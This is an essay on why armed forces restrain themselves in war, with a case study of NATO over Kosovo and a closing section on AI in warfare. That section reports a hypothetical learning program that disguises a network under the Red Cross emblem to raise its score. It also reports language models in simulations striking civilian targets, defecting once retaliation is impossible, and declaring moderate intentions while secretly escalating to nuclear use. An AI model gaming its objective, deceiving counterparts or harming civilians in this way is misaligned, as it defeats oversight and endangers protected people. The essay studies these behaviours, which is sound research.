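Even in 1945, when Germany could no longer retaliate, the Allies treated German prisoners far less brutally than Germany had treated Soviet ones. They must have had other reasons for restraint. Scholars have looked for these reasons in military advantage, domestic politics, the opinion of outsiders, the training of soldiers and moral norms. Several of these may restrain the same army at once, but they fail under different conditions.

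### Restraint that helps an army win

A soldier may surrender if he expects food and a bunk, but he will probably fight on if he expects to be shot. Each soldier who surrenders is one the other army doesn't have to risk its own soldiers to kill. Late in the Second World War, the United States tried to encourage surrenders by treating prisoners well.

Similar reasoning applies to civilians in a guerrilla war, where villagers decide which side to help. *The Roots of Restraint in War*, a 2018 ICRC study by Terry and McQuinn, cites survey evidence from Afghanistan that support for the Taliban rose when the NATO-led coalition harmed civilians, but support for the coalition did not rise when the Taliban harmed them. The coalition therefore had a military reason to hold its fire even where the law would have allowed some civilian deaths, while the Taliban had less reason to do so.

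An armed group that lives off the local population also has a motive to keep it alive and cooperative. In Sierra Leone, the Revolutionary United Front paid for its war with diamonds, which it could extract by holding a few mines with several hundred recruits, and it was extremely violent. The Maoists in Nepal had to tax villages and shops, and they were known for their discipline. In April 2017, three armed forces fought over the town of Kodok in South Sudan and looted all of it except the hospital, whose wooden doors the ICRC had padlocked before leaving. The ICRC had asked every side to spare the building, but similar appeals had failed elsewhere in the country. It concluded that the hospital was spared in large part because the commanders wanted the population to stay.

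In *Fear, Hope, and War*, an unpublished draft, Belanger (2014) tested more generally whether good conduct helps a state at war. He assumes that a war ends when each side prefers settling to fighting. A state can bring this about by making fighting worse for its enemy or by making a settlement more attractive, and Belanger expects states that do both to fare better than states that rely on force alone. He uses compliance with the laws of war to measure how attractive a state makes settlement, since an enemy has little reason to make peace with a government that breaks truces and shoots prisoners.

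Belanger applied this to Morrow and Jo's ratings of 48 wars between 1899 and 1991. On average, states that complied got better results and states whose enemies complied got worse ones. The most reliable advantage came from complying more than the enemy did. The pattern appeared on all nine issues except armistices, perhaps because a state can use a truce to prepare its next attack.

Another possible explanation for these results is that success causes good conduct. An army that is winning easily has little need to bomb cities or work its prisoners to death. Belanger repeated his tests using other scholars' models of why states win, which should remove some of this effect. But the ratings cover whole wars, so they cannot show whether the good conduct came before the success. Good conduct can also be expensive. During parts of the First World War, Austria-Hungary spent more on looking after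 its 1.8 million prisoners than on explosives.

The political scientist Alexander Downes explained in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006) why governments often expect to gain from targeting civilians. Some do it because a long war of attrition has made them desperate to win and to save their own soldiers' lives. Others want to annex territory whose inhabitants might later rebel. The Soviet Union had a similar motive when it shot more than 20,000 Polish captives in 1940, many of them officers who could have led a resistance. Valentino, Huth and Croco also linked the killing of civilians to attrition and conquest.

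Military usefulness can therefore explain atrocities as easily as restraint. A commander who spares a town because doing so helps him win has no reason to spare it once he believes that destroying it would help more. He may be wrong. Researchers have found, for example, that terrorists who attack civilians rarely achieve their goals, but many groups have tried it.

The statistical evidence on when armies kill most is also weaker than it looks. The Wilson Quarterly's *Victims of War*, a review of Downes's later book, points out that historians know military deaths in the First World War to the nearest million but cannot estimate civilian deaths even that closely. The review also objects that Downes treats "civilian" and "noncombatant" as synonyms, although army doctors are noncombatants and some civilians fight.

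### Elected governments and their voters

People whose government respects their rights may expect it to respect its enemies' rights too, and a leader who has to win elections may fear being blamed for a massacre. Wallace found that democracies were less likely to abuse prisoners severely, which fits this explanation.

Experiments give some idea of what voters want. Researchers described wars and attacks to 3,000 American citizens, varying the cause of the war and the details of each attack. The respondents preferred attacks on combatants and military objects to attacks on civilians and civilian objects. This preference is close to the rule of distinction, which few of them can have learned from the treaties.

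Voters may also want restraint because they worry about how their own captured soldiers will be treated, and Chilton's survey experiment gives this idea some support. If so, fear of retaliation explains part of the good record of democracies. Domestic politics is therefore only partly an alternative explanation to reciprocity, since it may be one way the threat of retaliation influences a government.

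Downes, in *Targeting Civilians in War*, is much less hopeful about democracies. He argues that they have been especially likely to target civilians when desperate. An elected leader who loses a war is likely to lose office, and voters facing heavy casualties may accept any method that promises to end the fighting. Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War contributed to hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths, and Britain and the United States later burned German and Japanese cities. In the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq, the United States and its allies killed civilians but did not target them. Downes attributes this to their winning quickly and decisively against much weaker opponents, and he doubts that the restraint would necessarily survive a war against a stronger opponent.

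Wallace and Downes may both be right, since Wallace studied prisoners and Downes studied civilians. When the enemy holds a democracy's soldiers, those soldiers' relatives at home are voters with a direct reason to oppose the abuse of enemy prisoners. Voters have no comparable reason to protect enemy civilians unless the enemy can bomb the voters' own towns.

Voters also judge their own army leniently. *Norms, National Identity, and Public Support for Prosecuting Soldiers* describes survey experiments in the United States and Britain, prompted by evidence that people's willingness to hold soldiers accountable varies with the soldiers' nationality. The experiments tested four kinds of message meant to increase support for prosecuting soldiers who kill civilians. Only the message about the principled conduct of close allies worked in both countries, and its effect depended heavily on which ally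 it named.

### Allies, trading partners and foreign opinion

Few belligerents can fight without outside weapons, loans, trade or diplomatic recognition, and they may lose these if outsiders come to see them as criminals. Rebels who want a state of their own have a particularly strong motive for restraint, because existing states must agree to recognise it.

This works only if outsiders care whether combatants follow the laws of war. In 2019 political scientists tested whether they do in surveys of 2,009 Americans, 2,051 French people and 2,198 Britons. Each respondent read about an unnamed foreign government fighting an unnamed rebel group. The researchers randomly described each side as either "following" or "violating" international laws on how combatants may fight, and kept the rest of those sentences the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was mostly between 0.35 and 0.45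 for a side that violated the laws and between 0.5 and 0.6 for one that followed them. The gap was smallest among the French and largest among the British.

Expressing approval commits respondents to little, so the researchers also asked what they wanted their own governments to do. Respondents were generally more willing to send economic aid to a side that complied with the law. Support for sending troops remained low, but among Americans the share willing to intervene on the rebels' behalf rose from about 8.5% to 16% when the rebels complied. Surprisingly, in a smaller American survey in 2024, compliance mattered more to respondents when they were told that important American interests were at stake, which is when sceptics expect people to forget about law.

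The respondents also judged each side separately. When the rebels violated the law, respondents did not approve any less of a government that complied with it, or excuse one that broke it. A state that wants the approval of foreigners who think like these respondents therefore still has a reason to obey the law after its enemy has broken it.

The obvious weakness is that the respondents received one clear statement about each side and had no reason to doubt it. In a real war, both sides accuse each other, and a side skilled at propaganda may win approval without showing restraint. Public sympathy may also fail to lead to action, as it did during the Rwandan genocide.

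Evidence from actual wars supports the same conclusion as the surveys. Another team of political scientists used Valentino, Huth and Croco's data on civilian deaths, which contain 148 records of how a state behaved in a war or an occupation between 1900 and 2003. For each state, they calculated how much of its trade was with countries that had ratified the relevant treaties, and how much of its allies' military strength belonged to such countries. States that depended more on ratifiers killed fewer civilians. The researchers found no sign that a state's own ratification affected this pattern.

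This may help to explain why Valentino, Huth and Croco found no effect from a state's own treaty membership. A treaty might restrain a government that needs to keep the support of its allies and trading partners, even if its own signature has little effect. This is a form of linkage, but the allies and trading partners punish the violator, so the victims do not need an army that can retaliate.

To test whether states that care about civilians simply choose allies who care too, the researchers accounted for whether a state and most of its partners were democracies, were European or shared a legal system. The pattern remained, as it did when they kept only one randomly chosen record from each war. But in several of the checks, the effect of allies or of trade was significant only at the 10% level. The data also contain no record of an ally threatening to withdraw help, so the pressure is an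 inference.

Concern for outside opinion can be temporary. Terry and McQuinn cite research on the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, between 1994 and 2003. The group reduced its violence during peace negotiations and resumed it more intensely whenever one of seven mediation attempts broke down.

### Training, discipline and comrades

Whatever a government's reasons for restraint, its soldiers have to exercise it, so armies train them in the law and punish those who break it. In 2004 the ICRC advised armies to concentrate on orders and sanctions and avoid moral appeals, because moral values seemed to shift with the reasons for fighting, but the 2018 study changed that advice.

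Its evidence on regular armies comes from Andrew Bell's research with 409 members of the Australian army and 1,030 members of the Philippine army. In one experiment, soldiers advised their commander whether to attack a valuable target, a bomb-maker in a residential area, when the attack would probably kill civilians. Some Australian soldiers also learned that the unit's legal officer thought the attack unlawful, some that most of their comrades thought it unethical, and some both. Officers' support for the attack fell furthest when they heard both objections. Either objection affected enlisted soldiers less.

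Soldiers in both armies said that their comrades' opinions and "army values" influenced them more than the prospect of punishment, and that punishment under their own country's military law influenced them more than punishment under international law. Bell also varied the share of a soldier's unit that opposed an attack. Opposition by half the unit moved opinion towards restraint, and opposition by more than half added little. An army might therefore protect civilians fairly well without persuading every soldier that it should.

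Better training in the laws of war seems to increase restraint. In the ICRC's *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (2024), a researcher reports surveying 1,126 American officer trainees whose programmes taught the laws of war with different intensity. When presented with dilemmas involving military advantage, the safety of their own soldiers and the safety of civilians, those with more training put more weight on protecting civilians. Terry and McQuinn also cite combat data from Iraq and Afghanistan, where American units whose officers had received more intensive training committed less violence against civilians.

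Exhausted soldiers may not behave as they said they would in a survey. During one exercise, instructors at Australia's Royal Military College deprived cadets of sleep and food for a week and then tried to involve them in simulated crimes, and many went along. When the instructors played back anonymous recordings in the classroom, the cadets were shocked and said the experience had taught them more than anything else about the need to have firm principles before combat.

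Loyalty to comrades can also protect criminals. Soldiers who would risk their lives for each other may refuse to report each other, which helps explain why eleven formal investigations between 1971 and 2009 failed to end hazing and other abuse in the Australian armed forces. Terry and McQuinn add that soldiers find it hard to keep obeying the law when the enemy persistently breaks it, so reciprocity affects even well-trained armies.

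A more basic objection is that discipline makes soldiers do what their commanders want, including murder. Of Colombia's two main guerrilla movements, the larger, the FARC, was organised like an army, with ranks, daily drills and membership for life, while the ELN had looser control over its units. Both punished rape with death, and both seem to have committed it much less often than the paramilitary groups they fought. But the FARC committed seven times as many massacres of civilians as the ELN and planted ten times as many landmines, even allowing for its greater size. Its ideology justified killing "class enemies", and its fighters mostly obeyed orders.

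### Norms that need no enforcement

Terry and McQuinn distinguish degrees to which a soldier can adopt a rule. He may follow it only because he expects punishment or reward, or because his comrades follow it and he wants to belong. Eventually it may become part of how he sees himself, so that he would follow it even if nobody were watching and the enemy had already broken it. They quote the historian John Keegan, who thought that nothing could replace honour as a way of enforcing decency in battle, since there are no judges or policemen where the killing happens.

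Governments may adopt rules in a similar way. The political scientist Richard Price made the best-known case for this in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He argued that neither deterrence nor the limited military value of gas fully explains why states have so rarely used it. Over several decades, diplomats, soldiers and the public had come to treat gas as a weapon that no civilised state would use. This made it shameful in a way that high explosive never became, so generals had to justify proposing gas but not an artillery barrage.

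The legal scholar Mark Osiel emphasised the honour of professional soldiers. His book *The End of Reciprocity* (2009) asks why the United States should restrain itself against terrorists who show no restraint in return. Part of his answer is that American officers have their own standard of conduct, which does not depend on who the enemy is. In early 2003 senior military lawyers objected to harsh interrogation methods that civilian officials wanted to use on captured terrorism suspects, but they did not stop the government. Some of the lawyers warned that such methods would put captured Americans at risk, so their motives included fear of retaliation as well as honour.

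Proving that a norm caused restraint is difficult because the evidence is usually the restraint itself. The clearest evidence would be a state that kept a rule to its own serious disadvantage when its enemy could not retaliate and no ally or voter would have objected to its breaking the rule. Such cases are rare, and Italy in Ethiopia and Japan in China used gas against enemies who could not retaliate in kind. A norm also protects enemies only if those who hold it think those enemies matter morally. If the Italian and Japanese governments felt any shame about using gas, it did not extend to people they regarded as inferior.

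### NATO over Kosovo

These explanations can be compared in NATO's war over Kosovo. From 24 March to 9 June 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop its government's campaign against Kosovo's Albanian population. Yugoslavia gained a little leverage by capturing three American soldiers, and its forces could take revenge on the Kosovo Albanians whom NATO meant to protect. But it could not bomb civilians in NATO countries, so fear of retaliation in kind could not have protected the people of Belgrade.

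According to the *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, written in 2000 by a committee of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal (ICTY), NATO aircraft flew 10,484 strike sorties and released 23,614 munitions. These killed about 500 civilians, or roughly one for every 47 munitions, and about two thirds of the deaths occurred in twelve incidents. The committee concluded that NATO had been trying to hit what it believed were military targets, and that the figures did not suggest a campaign aimed at killing civilians. In the Second World War, several of the same countries had used bombers that could be relied on, at best, to strike within one to five miles of their target, and had burned whole districts to break civilian morale.

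This conclusion needs some caution because the committee worked only from documents and relied heavily on NATO's press statements. It sent NATO questions in February 2000 and received a general reply three months later. CBS News (2000) reported that the committee had not interviewed anyone who directed or flew the campaign. The number of deaths is not in serious doubt, however, because Yugoslavia's own count of about 495 was close to Human Rights Watch's.

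NATO accepted some harm that it might have avoided. For part of the campaign, its aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of many of Yugoslavia's defences, but pilots at that height might be unable to check a target with the naked eye. Critics accused NATO of fighting a "zero casualty" war at the expense of civilians. The committee replied that flying high was not unlawful in itself and that modern sensors had made up for the distance in the vast majority of cases. It left open how much danger commanders must expose their own forces to in order to spare civilians, which it listed as an unresolved question about proportionality.

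On 12 April an aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge and hit a passenger train that had just come into view. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. The committee considered the bridge a lawful target and thought nobody had aimed at the train, but disagreed about whether the second bomb had been reckless. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said the pilot "believed he still had to accomplish his mission". The crew finished the task out of discipline, and a less dutiful crew might have flown home.

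The bombing of Serbian state television looks more deliberate. At 2.20 in the morning on 23 April, NATO struck the station's central studio in Belgrade, killing an estimated 10 to 17 people, according to the ICTY committee that reviewed the campaign. The committee wrote that a broadcaster that only spreads propaganda in support of a war is not a lawful target, though one used for military communications can be. It recommended against any criminal investigation, and the tribunal's prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, accepted that recommendation. Amnesty International (2000) responded to the review. Fear of prosecution may have had some effect beforehand, but nobody in NATO faced a trial.

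Each motive explains some of this conduct. Domestic politics best explains why NATO's planes flew so high, because voters in NATO countries were reluctant to lose pilots in a war that did not threaten them. Voters may also have disliked pictures of dead Serbian civilians, but when the two concerns conflicted, NATO put its crews' safety first.

Outside opinion probably did more to protect Serbian civilians. NATO was fighting without authorisation from the UN Security Council and justified the war on humanitarian grounds, so each mistake damaged its case. The day after the train was hit, Clark showed reporters in Brussels the cockpit footage and expressed regret. The Yugoslav government could not bomb NATO's cities, but it could try to turn foreign opinion and NATO's own voters against the war, and it published two volumes on what it called NATO crimes.

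At first, NATO also had little military reason to attack civilians. It was far stronger than Yugoslavia and had precise weapons, so it could expect to win without doing so. After weeks without a settlement, NATO leaders meeting in Washington on 23 April agreed to add military industry, media and other "strategic" targets to the list. Downes's theory would predict that a frustrated democracy would move in this direction, although NATO never came close to wartime city bombing.

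The effects of training and norms are harder to separate from those of the other reasons for restraint. NATO crews had learned to attack military targets, and their governments may have regarded another Dresden as unthinkable. But the campaign did not test how strong these norms were, because NATO was never desperate and gave up little by obeying the principle of distinction. Where greater care might have led to pilots' deaths, NATO accepted more risk to civilians.

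Although Kosovo is a single and unusually favourable case, it refutes the claim that only fear of retaliation restrains states. NATO's other motives depended on its having voters, allies, a reputation and trained crews, and a belligerent without these would have had less reason to hold back. The table lists what each motive depends on and when it tends to fail.

| Motive | Feature of human belligerents on which it depends | When it tends to fail |
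|---|---|---|
| Military usefulness | Enemy soldiers who can choose to surrender, and civilians whose help or labour the army needs | In wars of attrition and conquest, or when the army can do without local people |
| Domestic politics | A public that learns what its army does, cares about it and can remove its leaders | When voters fear defeat, or value their own soldiers' lives far above those of foreigners |
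| Outside approval | Allies, trading partners or foreign publics whose support the belligerent needs | When the belligerent can manage alone, or can hide or deny its conduct |
| Discipline and training | Soldiers who care about punishment and their comrades' respect, under commanders who want restraint | When commanders order the crime, or comrades conceal it |
| Internalised norms | A conscience or sense of honour that extends to the enemy's people | Under exhaustion, or when soldiers and leaders think that the enemy does not count |

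## AI systems in today's armies and war simulations

Several of these motives depend on soldiers, who may fear capture, want their comrades' respect or pity the enemy. Armies now give some of the soldiers' work to machines. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 AI-enabled military systems that had become public by 2024, 14 of them already in service. One is Russia's Lancet, a drone that finds a target and crashes into it. Russia has used it widely in Ukraine, and it reportedly uses AI to choose targets by itself.

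An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some weapons can switch between waiting for a person's approval and acting alone. In either mode, they are used by human governments, which still have something to lose from retaliation, though how much varies from one law of war to another.

### Which rules retaliation still protects

Distinction is the least affected. A government that replaces its infantry with robots still has cities that an enemy with enough range can bomb. Cheap long-range drones may even let weaker states retaliate when they previously couldn't, as Ukraine was able to do against Russian oil refineries by 2024. But these drones also make initial attacks on cities cheaper, so civilians could end up better or worse off.

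The rule on prisoners depends more on having soldiers at risk. In the simple repeated game, retaliation deterred any government whose weight on the future, δ, was at least 0.25, largely because each side stood to lose 6 through harm to its own people. Suppose this loss is the suffering of captured soldiers. If robots take over enough of the fighting to reduce the loss to 1, and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold rises to about 0.67. With no soldiers at risk, the threshold is 1, which no government reaches.

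Each side has its own threshold, so an army of machines fighting an army of people would have little reason to treat its prisoners well, because its enemy would hold few prisoners to retaliate against. Democracies' treatment of prisoners might change the most, since Wallace found signs that they are especially careful with captives when the enemy holds some of theirs.

None of this has happened yet on a large scale. Russia and Ukraine both rely heavily on drones, but they have still captured enough of each other's soldiers to hold large prisoner exchanges. Armies still need soldiers to hold ground, and drone crews and mechanics often work within the enemy's reach.

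Gas would also become harder to deter at the front, because it does not poison robots. A government with few soldiers in the field could use gas against enemy infantry without worrying much about gas in return. It would still have to worry about gas attacks on its cities, the kind of retaliation Churchill threatened in 1942.

Machines could make proportionality easier to respect. Over Kosovo, NATO kept its aircraft high to protect the crews, and critics said that civilians suffered as a result. An aircraft without a crew can fly low and look again before it fires, at the risk of losing only the aircraft. A government might not accept that risk to protect foreign civilians, particularly if its aircraft were scarce.

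Autonomous weapons also add to what Morrow calls noise. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the examples of a targeting system that learned in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert, and a border patrol robot that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. The other side then has to decide whether its enemy ordered the attack, deployed a faulty weapon or is lying about a malfunction. Withdrawing a faulty weapon would reassure the enemy much as a public court martial does, but an army that depends on the weapon may be slow to withdraw it.

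### Surrendering to a machine

Soldiers have been surrendering to machines for decades. In 1991 Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, waved white cloths at an unarmed American drone that was spotting targets for a battleship. Late in 2022 Ukraine published instructions for Russian soldiers who wanted to surrender to a drone. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier signalled his surrender to a Ukrainian drone. The drone's crew dropped him a note telling him to follow it, and he followed it to Ukrainian lines. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had taken a position in the Kharkiv region using only aerial drones and ground robots, and that the drones had then led the surrendering Russians to its lines.

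In Morrow's battlefield model, soldiers break the rules more often when they would suffer more from the enemy breaking them. By the same reasoning, a drone crew several kilometres away should find it easier to accept a surrender, because it risks only the drone if the surrender is fake. The crew also gains a captive whom its government can exchange.

A small attack drone cannot search, guard or feed a prisoner. If it is an explosive drone built for a one-way flight, sparing a soldier who surrenders means wasting the drone or finding another target before the battery runs out. Leading him back takes time, and soldiers may have to leave cover to collect him.

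In all these cases people watched the pictures and decided what to do. An autonomous weapon would have to recognise a surrender by itself, from a raised hand or a piece of cloth. Enemies who doubted it could do this would probably keep fighting, so an army that wants surrenders has a selfish reason to build weapons that recognise them reliably.

### The argument from moral reciprocity

Some philosophers would ban autonomous weapons no matter how well they followed the rules. In *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, Brand (2023) uses reciprocity to argue for a ban, but by reciprocity he means something different from the fear of retaliation.

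Brand starts from the idea that the laws of war express a duty to treat every person as having value in themselves. He argues that such a duty is genuine only if it binds everyone, whatever their role. A civilian who demands that a soldier not shoot her because she is a bystander must accept that he could make the same demand of her if their roles were reversed. Both must therefore be the kind of being that could occupy either role. Brand argues that a machine could not, above all because it is not concerned with its own death as people are. He concludes that a machine can never share the duty, and so has no place in a war fought under these rules.

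Other philosophers had objected that machines cannot recognise the human value of the people they target. Brand thinks this objection might not always apply, since a better machine might one day recognise that value. He intends his own argument to hold however good the technology becomes, because it depends on what a machine is rather than what it can do.

One objection to rejecting autonomous weapons on principle is that they might save lives. If they cut deaths by even a tenth, it would be hard to refuse them. Brand replies that military strategy causes most unlawful deaths, so governments could reduce those deaths by changing strategy, without autonomous weapons. He admits the objection deserves more discussion, because replacing even one combatant with a machine saves a life.

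Another objection is that cruise missiles and long-range artillery do not respect their targets either, so Brand's argument would ban them too and force armies back to bloodier fighting at close range. Brand answers that wars have become less deadly mainly because of smaller-scale fighting and better healthcare, not long-range weapons. This doesn't explain why autonomous weapons should be treated differently from missiles. If a missile is acceptable because the officer who launches it is a mortal person bound by the duty, the same reasoning would cover an autonomous weapon sent out by such an officer. Brand needs to show that the machine has taken over the officer's role, which is easier to believe of a weapon that hunts by itself for weeks than of one that flies for ten minutes over a marked battlefield.

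The argument concerns who can owe a duty to whom, and role reversal in Brand's sense is a thought experiment. Strategic reciprocity, the subject of Morrow's models, depends on what each side predicts the other will actually do. Either kind of reciprocity can exist without the other. A soldier owes a civilian a duty in Brand's sense even if nobody will avenge her. Two governments that despise each other's people can still refrain from bombing each other's cities because neither wants to lose its own.

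A machine that had something to lose might respond to threats even if it failed Brand's test. Passing the test, if a machine somehow did, might not stop it from killing civilians, since many mortal humans have killed them.

### Restraint that the law does not require

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. They still object to these weapons because the law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but seldom requires it, and a machine built to attack every lawful target would always use that permission.

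Shany and Shereshevsky take their main example from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had a clear view of an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. The law allowed him to fire, but he did not, partly because a man in that state looked to him like a fellow creature and not like a fascist. The political theorist Michael Walzer collected this story with several similar ones, and Shany and Shereshevsky conclude from them that war leaves room for people to step out of their roles. They want a human operator to be able to intervene in each targeting decision while the attack is under way.

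Critics of autonomous weapons value a person's ability to decline to attack for any reason, including one that nobody foresaw. Their argument does not rest on compassion alone, since soldiers also feel anger and cruelty, and defenders of the weapons point out that machines feel neither.

A government could program a weapon to show some mercy, for example by ignoring soldiers who are bathing or running away. But somebody would have to decide on each exception in advance, without seeing the soldier. A harder problem is that human discretion allows both mercy and abuse. An army that gave it up would lose Orwell's kind of restraint, but might also commit less of the looting and murder recorded in Morrow's data. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, because historians have records of many massacres but of very few occasions when someone decided not to fire.

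The argument is more relevant to reciprocity than Shany and Shereshevsky suggest. The truces on the Western Front depended on gunners who were free to miss on purpose. If a gun fires at every lawful target, front-line units cannot make such a truce unless someone at headquarters agrees to it. Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons might therefore end bargains between front-line units and leave only those between governments.

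This would affect civilians too. A commander may call off an attack that the proportionality rule allows because he cannot bear the thought of killing civilians, whereas a machine that attacked whenever the rule allowed would carry it out.

### A machine that learns to misuse the red cross

A weapon that learns by trial and error may find advantages that its makers never considered. Jonathan Kwik, an international lawyer, and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence technology firm, give the example of a program that defends a military computer network and earns a higher score when fewer attacks succeed (*Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?*, Lieber Institute, 2025).

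Such a program may already be able to set up decoys that make its network look like something else. It could learn from past data, or from the many web pages that explain the Red Cross's protected status, that attackers tend to leave the ICRC's systems alone. Disguising its own network as the ICRC's would then improve its score. Kwik and Wiese describe a hypothetical case, but each step uses abilities that such programs have or that developers are working on.

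They think the disguise would be unlawful even if no human intended or foresaw it, because the 1977 protocol bans misuse of the emblem outright. The program could, it seems, lawfully pose as an ordinary civilian network purely for defence, since the law forbids feigning civilian status mainly when the aim is to kill, injure or capture. It is less clear what counts as an emblem online, where a web address or a piece of hidden data might serve the same purpose as a flag.

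The trick works only because the enemy respects the emblem, and it would stop working once the enemy noticed. Attackers might then stop trusting the emblem on real hospitals. A government has reason to care because some of those hospitals hold its own wounded. The program has no such reason unless its score includes that loss of protection. In repeated-game terms, its makers have included the gain from a violation but left out the loss from retaliation.

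Kwik and Wiese suggest an extra stage of training in which people mark the identities that the program must never copy. They also recommend that protected organisations adopt digital emblems that carry a certificate, which are much harder to fake. The ICRC has developed such an emblem, and a NATO cyber defence centre included it in an exercise.

### Language models as military planners

Armies are also testing large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so far mainly for planning and advice. In 2025 the United States began paying for Thunderforge, a project in which language models draft operational plans and test them in simulated wars. Shany and Shereshevsky see an important difference between these systems and autonomous weapons, because a person can still refuse the advice. Critics reply that people under pressure tend to accept a computer's recommendations.

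In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested what models choose when they make the decisions themselves. In each simulation, copies of a single model ran six unnamed nations in a crisis that turned into an air war. On each of 14 turns, every nation chose three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of the possible strikes hit plainly civilian targets: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Five others hit sites with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models, setting the crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

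| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Share of simulations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 3.47 | about two thirds |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.50 | about one third |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 0.90 | about one sixth |

All three models therefore broke the rule of distinction, though rarely. Even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in only about 1.4% of the 252 actions the six nations could take in a simulation. With so few runs, the only statistically reliable difference in the number of strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The region made little difference to civilian strikes. The models chose strikes on mixed-use sites much more often, about 15 to 17 times per simulation.

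Drinkall also gave each strike on a civilian or mixed-use target an expected number of deaths based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Retaliation might explain this, with each strike provoking a worse one, but his measures do not separate first strikes from responses. The models may instead have expected the later stages of a war to be more violent.

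The design probably encouraged violence, since half of the listed actions were strikes. Drinkall acknowledges this and the lack of human players for comparison. His figures are better evidence of differences between models than of how often any of them would bomb a hospital.

### Language models in repeated games

Other experiments come closer to testing reciprocity because they use the prisoner's dilemma. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 kinds of game. The models knew that the prisoner's dilemma would last ten rounds. Each player scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the other player scored 0.

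Three of the newer models clearly responded to their opponents' behavior. The table shows how often each model cooperated, depending on its opponent's move in the previous round.

| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 64.8% | 4.8% |

These models reciprocated, but others did not. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated only 1.5% of the time, whatever its opponent did. A model's behaviour is also weak evidence of how its successor will behave. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over a few generations, while among Google's it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A government that replaced its software with a newer version might change its conduct in war without intending to.

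In the last round, when nobody can retaliate, people usually cooperate about 10% to 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro, which had cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round, never cooperated in the tenth. The theory predicts this behavior from a side restrained only by fear of retaliation. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, although they may just not have worked out that defecting was safe.

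de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds against scripted opponents. A generous opponent rewarded cooperation and was lenient about defection. An extortionate one cooperated just often enough to keep the model cooperating while taking the larger share. Some models also learned beforehand that the opponent had a cooperative or a selfish reputation, and after each round they saw a picture of its face, which might show joy, regret or anger.

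The older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated much more with generous opponents. On a scale of influence from 0 to 1, the opponent's strategy scored 0.96 for Claude 3.5 and 0.32 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 0.18 for people in an earlier experiment with the same design. These models therefore responded to their opponent's conduct more consistently than people did. GPT-4o also gave reputation much weight (0.66, against 0.02 for people), which would make it easy to mislead with propaganda.

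De Melo and colleagues checked whether the models understood the prisoner's dilemma by giving them another game in which cooperating is the better choice whatever the opponent does. The older models did not reliably cooperate even there, which suggests that some of their apparent strategy was imitation. The newer Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, these newer models based their choices mainly on the opponent's strategy and reputation. Some kept cooperating to the end, and others defected in the last round.

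### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put models in a setting more like a war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player learned that it was an accident.

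After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time. Players used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when losing badly.

In these crises, restraint did not bring restraint in return. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced moderate moves and then made them. Its opponents came to rely on this and escalated, and it lost all four of those games against the other models. Restraint lasted only when GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 40 turns. A game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

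GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. It won six of its eight deadline games against the other models, sometimes by striking on the last turn after a long period of restraint. In one, it waited until turn 19 and then launched a nuclear campaign. This looks like the final-round problem in the repeated game, though Payne's deadline scenarios also differed from the others in other ways. GPT-5.2 still followed something like the rule of distinction in the turn-19 attack, limiting it to military targets and avoiding cities, but the simulation's accident rule then turned the attack into an all-out nuclear war. In another game, Gemini 3 Flash threatened to launch its missiles at the enemy's population centres.

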